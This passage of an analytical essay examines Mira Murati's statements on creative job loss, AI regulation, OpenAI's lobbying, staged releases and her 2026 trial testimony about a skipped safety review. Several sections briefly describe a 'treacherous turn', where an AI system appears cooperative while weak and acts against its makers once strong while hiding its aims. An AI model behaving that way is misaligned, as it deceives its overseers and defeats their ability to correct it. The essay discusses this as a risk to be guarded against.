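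The reply at least included examples, but 80 Level, whose readers make games and digital art, thought it had just increased the anger because it seemed to mean that only museum pieces deserved protection. Much commercial art is meant to be temporary, and the people who make it often have the most to fear from image generators.

### Whether creative jobs are going away

In the remark, Murati predicted that some creative jobs would disappear, though she hedged with "maybe". Her prediction was milder than that of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop" to The Atlantic in July 2023.

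In June 2024 the evidence about AI's effect on creative jobs was thin and mixed. Lake cited a report that freelance job postings on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr had fallen by as much as 21 per cent. PetaPixel cited the payments company Klarna's claim that AI would save it $10 million in a year, at the expense of photographers, but also a recruitment firm's estimate that companies had added at least 200,000 creative jobs in 2023.

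Better studies followed in 2025. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu analysed nearly 1.4 million job posts on a large freelancing platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared posts for writing and coding, which ChatGPT can partly do, with posts for work it could not easily take over. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent relative to the comparison group. Posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators arrived. The comparison helps separate the effect of AI from a general slump in freelancing, though it cannot show whether clients hired someone elsewhere.

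Teutloff and colleagues, in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (2025), sorted freelance job posts into 116 groups by skill and compared demand after ChatGPT's release with the trend expected without it. Demand fell by 20 to 50 per cent in the groups where ChatGPT could replace the worker, including writing and translation. Demand for jobs lasting one to three weeks fell most. Overall demand on the platform rose, but the growth was in other kinds of work.

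Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found that chatbots had no measurable effect on the pay or hours of Danish employees. The study linked survey answers from about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including journalists and marketing professionals, to official records. Its estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 1 per cent in pay or hours.

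These results are compatible. A client can stop ordering product descriptions from a freelancer overnight, while an employer with a salaried writer is more likely to give that person other work. Denmark also differs from the global market in which freelancers compete. The studies support Murati's forecast for paid freelance assignments in writing, translation and illustration, but they do not show that whole creative professions are disappearing. Their data end in 2024 or earlier, and the models have improved greatly since then, so the effect could now be considerably larger.

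### Whether some of them should have existed

The other half of the sentence, that some of these jobs perhaps "shouldn't have been there", is a value judgement that employment figures cannot settle. A sympathetic listener could take it to mean that nobody should have to spend their working life resizing banner advertisements, but it is just as easy to hear contempt for the people who do. Murati later talked of freeing artists from repetitive work, which suggests that she meant something closer to the sympathetic reading, but she did not say so on stage.

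Either way, someone was paying for the work. A shop that commissions a plain drawing for a leaflet doesn't need great art, and the drawing may be exactly what it wants. If a machine can make the drawing more cheaply, the shop has a reason to stop paying the illustrator, but that doesn't mean the commission was a mistake.

The quality of the output is also a poor guide to which jobs AI will take. Clients switch to AI when the result is good enough for the price, so it can replace competent work as well as bad. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid, which supports Murati's expectation that simple work would go first. But simple work, such as writing a clear instruction leaflet, may still be excellent.

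Routine work also helps pay for creative work. Collett surveyed 258 published novelists for a University of Cambridge report, *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025), and 39 per cent said generative AI had already reduced their income. Many novelists support themselves with jobs such as copywriting, and some reported losing these. The figures are self-reported, and worried novelists may have been more willing to answer, so the true share could be lower. Still, they show how losing "temporary" writing could reduce the amount of lasting writing, the opposite of what Murati hoped.

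80 Level took Murati to be implying that only beginners and less skilled artists would lose work, and found this insulting. Losing small commissions would also hurt beginners in practice, because many illustrators and translators use them to learn to meet a brief and find their first clients. The sharp fall in short assignments that Teutloff and colleagues measured is consistent with this worry, although they did not follow individual beginners to see whether fewer of them became established. Murati's picture of an artist who hands over the dull parts and keeps control of the vision fits someone who already has a career better than it fits a beginner, for whom the dull part may be the whole commission.

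## What Murati said about safety and regulation

Murati called for governments to get involved in AI in February 2023, a little over two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. When TIME asked whether it was too soon for policymakers and regulators to get involved, she said, "It's not too early." She described OpenAI as "a small group of people" that needed far more outside input, including from governments. She singled out the problem of how to govern the technology worldwide when bad actors could misuse it.

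### The call for regulation

TechNewsWorld asked lawyers, analysts and policy researchers what they thought of her answer. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said policymakers should first consider whether existing laws, such as those against discrimination, already covered the problem. The industry analyst Mark Vena feared that early intervention would stifle AI. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation wanted rules for particular uses of AI, because a self-driving car and a music generator raise different problems.

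Mason Kortz, of Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, gave the best reply to Huddleston. He agreed that general law already covers much of what AI does. If an autonomous car crashes, for example, the victim can sue for negligence. But many of these rules apply only after harm occurs, and Kortz thought it better to prevent harm where possible.

Murati supported regulation more firmly in the Associated Press interview *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati on Shepherding ChatGPT*, from April 2023. "These systems should be regulated," she said, and government regulators should be "very involved". But she rejected an open letter that called for a six-month pause on building models more powerful than GPT-4. She accepted some of the risks it described but did not think signing a letter was an effective way to build safety mechanisms, and she called some of its statements about OpenAI "just plain untrue". She said the company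 was not training GPT-5 and had spent six months on the safe development and deployment of GPT-4. She also mentioned work with other developers on basic, voluntary safety standards.

By October Murati had been calling for regulation for eight months, and Robison and Lev-Ram asked her to name the one or two most important pieces of it. Without naming a law, she said the most important thing people could do was understand the technology, and that AI would need a regulatory framework before it could become part of something like the electricity system.

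She then discussed models with "dangerous capabilities" and distinguished "normal" misuse from a "treacherous turn", in which a system seems cooperative while it is weak and acts against its makers once it is strong enough. She considered nuclear weapons the closest comparison. She thought regulation should reduce this danger too, but did not say what such regulation would require.

At Dartmouth in June 2024, she was more specific about what to regulate, saying "We've been advocating for more regulation on the frontier models," according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Doesn’t Need Safety Lessons from Ilya's Safe Superintelligence*. Frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time. The magazine also reported that she said OpenAI gave the government early access to new models.

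Murati consistently supported regulation, but her focus narrowed from "these systems" in general to the most advanced ones. She did not name a bill she supported in the TIME, Associated Press or Fortune interviews, and the reports of her Dartmouth talk do not mention one.

### OpenAI's lobbying

OpenAI did take positions on particular laws, and these are the main reason to doubt the value of the general statements. In *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (June 2023) reported on documents showing that the company had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Lobbied the EU To Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), OpenAI repeatedly argued in 2022 that the law should not treat its general-purpose systems, including GPT-3 and DALL·E 2, as "high risk". That label would have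 brought strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight.

When Murati told TIME that it was not too early for regulators to get involved, OpenAI had already asked some of them for lighter treatment. The two positions can be reconciled, because GPT-3 was much weaker than the models she had in mind at Dartmouth, and a person can reasonably want strict rules for strong models and looser ones for weak models. It is also reasonable to hold, as Castro did, that the danger usually lies in how a model is used. Castro's argument fits Murati's later statements less well, because a treacherous turn would be a fault in the model itself, whatever its owner intended.

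OpenAI's opposition to a California bill is harder to reconcile with Murati's statements. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, called for extra safety checks on models that cost more than $100 million to train. These were frontier models by almost any definition, so the bill was close to what Murati had asked for at Dartmouth. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose it on 21 August 2024, about ten weeks after that talk.

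In the letter, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued instead for a "clear federal framework", and the company warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers wrote a letter criticising the company's opposition.

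Congress had no comparable law ready, so defeating the bill meant that frontier developers in California would still have no binding checks of this kind. Preferring one national law to fifty state laws is nonetheless a respectable position, and companies in many industries share it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Murati was still chief technology officer when OpenAI sent the letter, but Kwon made the argument and she may have had no part in it. The letter is therefore weak evidence of her position, though it is good evidence of the company's. It also shows that her general support for regulation committed OpenAI to little.

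### Who is responsible for misuse

Blackburn, the Dartmouth moderator, raised the problem of fake videos, including one that seemed to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, surrendering. According to Golec, Murati said of OpenAI's technology that "it's our responsibility how it's used". But she also called it "a shared responsibility", and listed civil society, government, the media and content makers among those who shared it. She added that for this to work, a company has to give people access to the technology and tools to understand it.

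Two days later, in On with Kara Swisher, Swisher challenged her on this. She said people would sue a carmaker out of existence if it released cars as unfinished as the software technology companies release. Murati replied that all engineering carries risk, including building bridges and whole cities, and that people manage the risk with responsibility. She said that by consequences she meant a moral imperative to get the technology right, not necessarily regulation or legal measures.

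The comparison with bridges weakens her argument. An engineer who designs a bridge has to follow building codes and is legally responsible for mistakes, and nobody expects drivers to share responsibility for the design. Drivers are responsible for how they drive, just as a person who makes a fake video to deceive voters is responsible for the deception. Murati's idea is sound for that kind of misuse, but much less convincing for faults that only the developer can find or fix.

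Sharing responsibility also requires sharing information, and OpenAI limited what it shared. Murati told Swisher that the specific sources of OpenAI's training data were a trade secret that helped the company stay competitive. As an example of openness, she offered the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. People can learn a good deal about what a model does from that document and a free chatbot, but a regulator or a newspaper would also need to know what the model was trained on and how it performed in tests.

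Murati's statements about practical measures were better supported. OpenAI had begun adding metadata to its images under C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from, and had given testers a program for recognising pictures made with DALL·E. It was also studying watermarks for text. In each case, OpenAI acts first and other people can then use the result.

### Releasing systems in stages

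Murati's argument for iterative deployment hardly changed in these two years. "It's not enough to build this technology in a vacuum in a lab," she told the Associated Press in 2023, because developers need contact with the real world to find the technology's weaknesses. She told Swisher that OpenAI widens access once it is confident it can handle the unusual cases that early users bring up. The company had taken this approach with Sora's red teaming.

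Voice Engine, a program that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, is the best example in her favour. OpenAI built it in 2022 but still kept access very limited in June 2024 because it was working out how to prevent abuse. In May, however, OpenAI had announced a new model, GPT-4o, and made it free to all users. Murati defended this by saying that people understand a technology's limits better once they have used it. That may be true, but the same argument could equally support releasing a product quickly or slowly.

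OpenAI's staff had disagreed among themselves for years. In *Meet the Mind Behind ChatGPT*, Murati says that people had left to start other organisations because they disagreed with the company's deployment strategy. In May 2024, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the superalignment team, resigned. The team worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than today's, and OpenAI disbanded it after they left. Leike made the sharpest public criticism, writing on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

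Swisher asked whether Leike's criticism that OpenAI had put products first was fair. Murati praised Leike, who had worked with her for three years and had since joined Anthropic, a competitor. She disagreed with his criticism and said his team was only one of several working on safety. Swisher suggested that the critics thought the company just wanted the money, and Murati called this "overly cynical". She pointed to OpenAI's "track record" of releasing very capable models safely.

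The record is relevant to the products people were already using, but has little bearing on Leike's field, the control of future systems. Murati had treated that work as special in October 2023, when Robison and Lev-Ram asked her about the danger that AI might end civilisation. She answered that OpenAI had "a whole team dedicated to this" and a great deal of computing power for it. Eight months later the team no longer existed, and she told Swisher that other people at OpenAI were working on long-term alignment. She did not say how many, or how much of the computing power they had kept.

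Swisher also raised an open letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from warning the public about risks. Murati agreed that people should be able to voice such concerns. In a single question, Swisher brought up Leike's criticism and pressed her on why OpenAI needed stricter secrecy than other companies. Murati answered only the part about Leike.

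### Whether smarter systems are easier to direct

Murati argued that safety improves along with capability. She said at Dartmouth that the two are "not separate domains" and "go hand-in-hand". She thought it "much easier to direct a smarter system", because its developers can tell it what not to do.

She had explained the reasoning to the Associated Press a year earlier. Developers can train a model to follow an ambiguous or high-level instruction if it can understand the instruction, but aligning a model that cannot understand the goal is much harder.

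In the Swisher interview, Murati gave the example of a user asking for tips on shoplifting when the model has instructions both to be helpful and not to assist with anything illegal. A less intelligent model might try to satisfy both by listing ways to prevent shoplifting, which could give a thief useful ideas. A more intelligent model is more likely to notice how the list could be used. Her claim is plausible for the many everyday failures of this kind.

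But a system can understand an instruction perfectly and still not follow it. The treacherous turn that Murati described to Fortune is an example. A system would need considerable intelligence to carry it out, since it would have to know what its makers wanted in order to hide that it was doing something else. Greater capability makes this failure more dangerous and probably harder to detect. Murati's claim therefore holds for failures caused by misunderstanding, but may be false for failures caused by conflicting aims.

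A capable model can also be dangerous when it follows instructions. Murati told Swisher that current systems were already very capable of persuading people and influencing their beliefs. She called the possibility of someone controlling a society this way "incredibly scary". A model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful to a propagandist, unless its developer has taught it to refuse such requests.

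In her interview with Emily Chang, Murati said that models become more powerful as developers add data and make them larger, and that they become more reliable and safe "as you invest more on alignment and safety". This is more careful than her statement at Dartmouth. It means that a company could pay to make its models more powerful while neglecting their reliability and safety, which was Leike's complaint.

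### Her testimony about a safety review

Murati testified about OpenAI's safety procedures in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. The federal court in Oakland, California, played a recording of her testimony on 6 May 2026, Bensinger and Babu (2026) reported for Reuters.

OpenAI's deployment safety board is an internal body that reviews models before release. According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. She checked with Kwon and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. To be safe, she made sure the board reviewed the model.

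The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to a New Yorker report cited in *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. OpenAI announced it in November 2023, so if the report is right about the model, the dispute took place well before Murati told Swisher to look at the company's track record.

Her testimony partly supports that record, since the model did go through the review. But this happened because one executive doubted what the chief executive told her and asked somebody else. In October 2023 she had told Fortune that safety measures "can't just be policies and ideas" and that a company has to build them into its operations. The episode suggests OpenAI had not fully done so.

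Murati testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", and Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes her as saying that the issue was "about Sam creating chaos". She may well have seen the false statement as another example of that chaos. But the statement concerned a safety review, which would have mattered just as much if Altman had only been careless.

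Murati's account warrants caution because she now runs a competitor of OpenAI and was describing a private conversation. The outcome of the trial does not help verify it. A jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but Chang said afterwards that the case had failed on a technicality and that the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had breached their mission.

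### November 2023 and the question of who decides

The trial also changed what was known about Murati's part in Altman's dismissal, after which she was briefly interim chief executive. In June 2024 she told Swisher that Altman was a visionary, that the two had "a strong partnership" and that she pushed back when he pressed the team too hard. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she said in court that he undermined her role and pitted executives against one another.

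These complaints went back to September 2022. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document from that month in which Murati complained to Altman of "constant panic" and shifting priorities. She also wrote that OpenAI's most cited goal was to earn $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not mind how the company got there. This seems hard to reconcile with what she told Fortune a year later, that she felt confident about the structure of the company's incentives, though she could have believed that the structure was good and the management poor.

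Field writes that, by some accounts, Murati also gave Sutskever much of the material for the 52-page memo about Altman that he sent to the board. Helen Toner, then a board member, testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Within days of Altman's dismissal, however, Murati was working to bring him back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, and her signature was the first on a letter in which more than 750 employees threatened to leave.

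Toner harshly criticized Murati for this in her testimony: "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow ..." Murati's explanation is that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". A person can think both that a chief executive manages badly and that removing him overnight would destroy the company. Toner's narrower complaint, that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her staff how much her own conversations with the board had contributed to the decision, is harder to answer.

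Murati discussed the subject with Chang again in June 2026, in *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter*. She stood by the feedback she had given the board and thought OpenAI would quite likely have "imploded" if she had not acted. She said that, in hindsight, she would have thought longer about the lack of a transition plan.

When Chang asked whether the public should trust Altman, Murati did not answer directly. She said decision making "should not hinge on one person", because even well-intentioned people make mistakes, and there should be checks and balances. The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026) reported that her main concern was the concentration of big AI decisions in a few hands. In her own words, the way companies build AI is "very concentrated". She was talking partly about power and partly about method, since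 she went on to criticise laboratories for developing systems in isolation from the people who use them.

Murati has a stake in this argument because she presents her new company as more open than its rivals, but parts of the argument are much older. She told TIME in 2023 that OpenAI should bring AI "into the public consciousness", and in 2026 she still considered this the most important effect of ChatGPT.

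Her confidence in institutions had changed. In 2023 she trusted OpenAI's incentives and wanted government regulators closely involved. In 2026 she wanted more transparency and better-designed institutions, but said there did not have to be "an authority" that declares a system safe, because people could weigh for themselves what works for them. Leaving the decision to individuals suits a choice between two chatbots, but it is a poor way to deal with the dangerous capabilities she had compared to nuclear weapons, since a person who declines to use such a system is still exposed to what others do with it.
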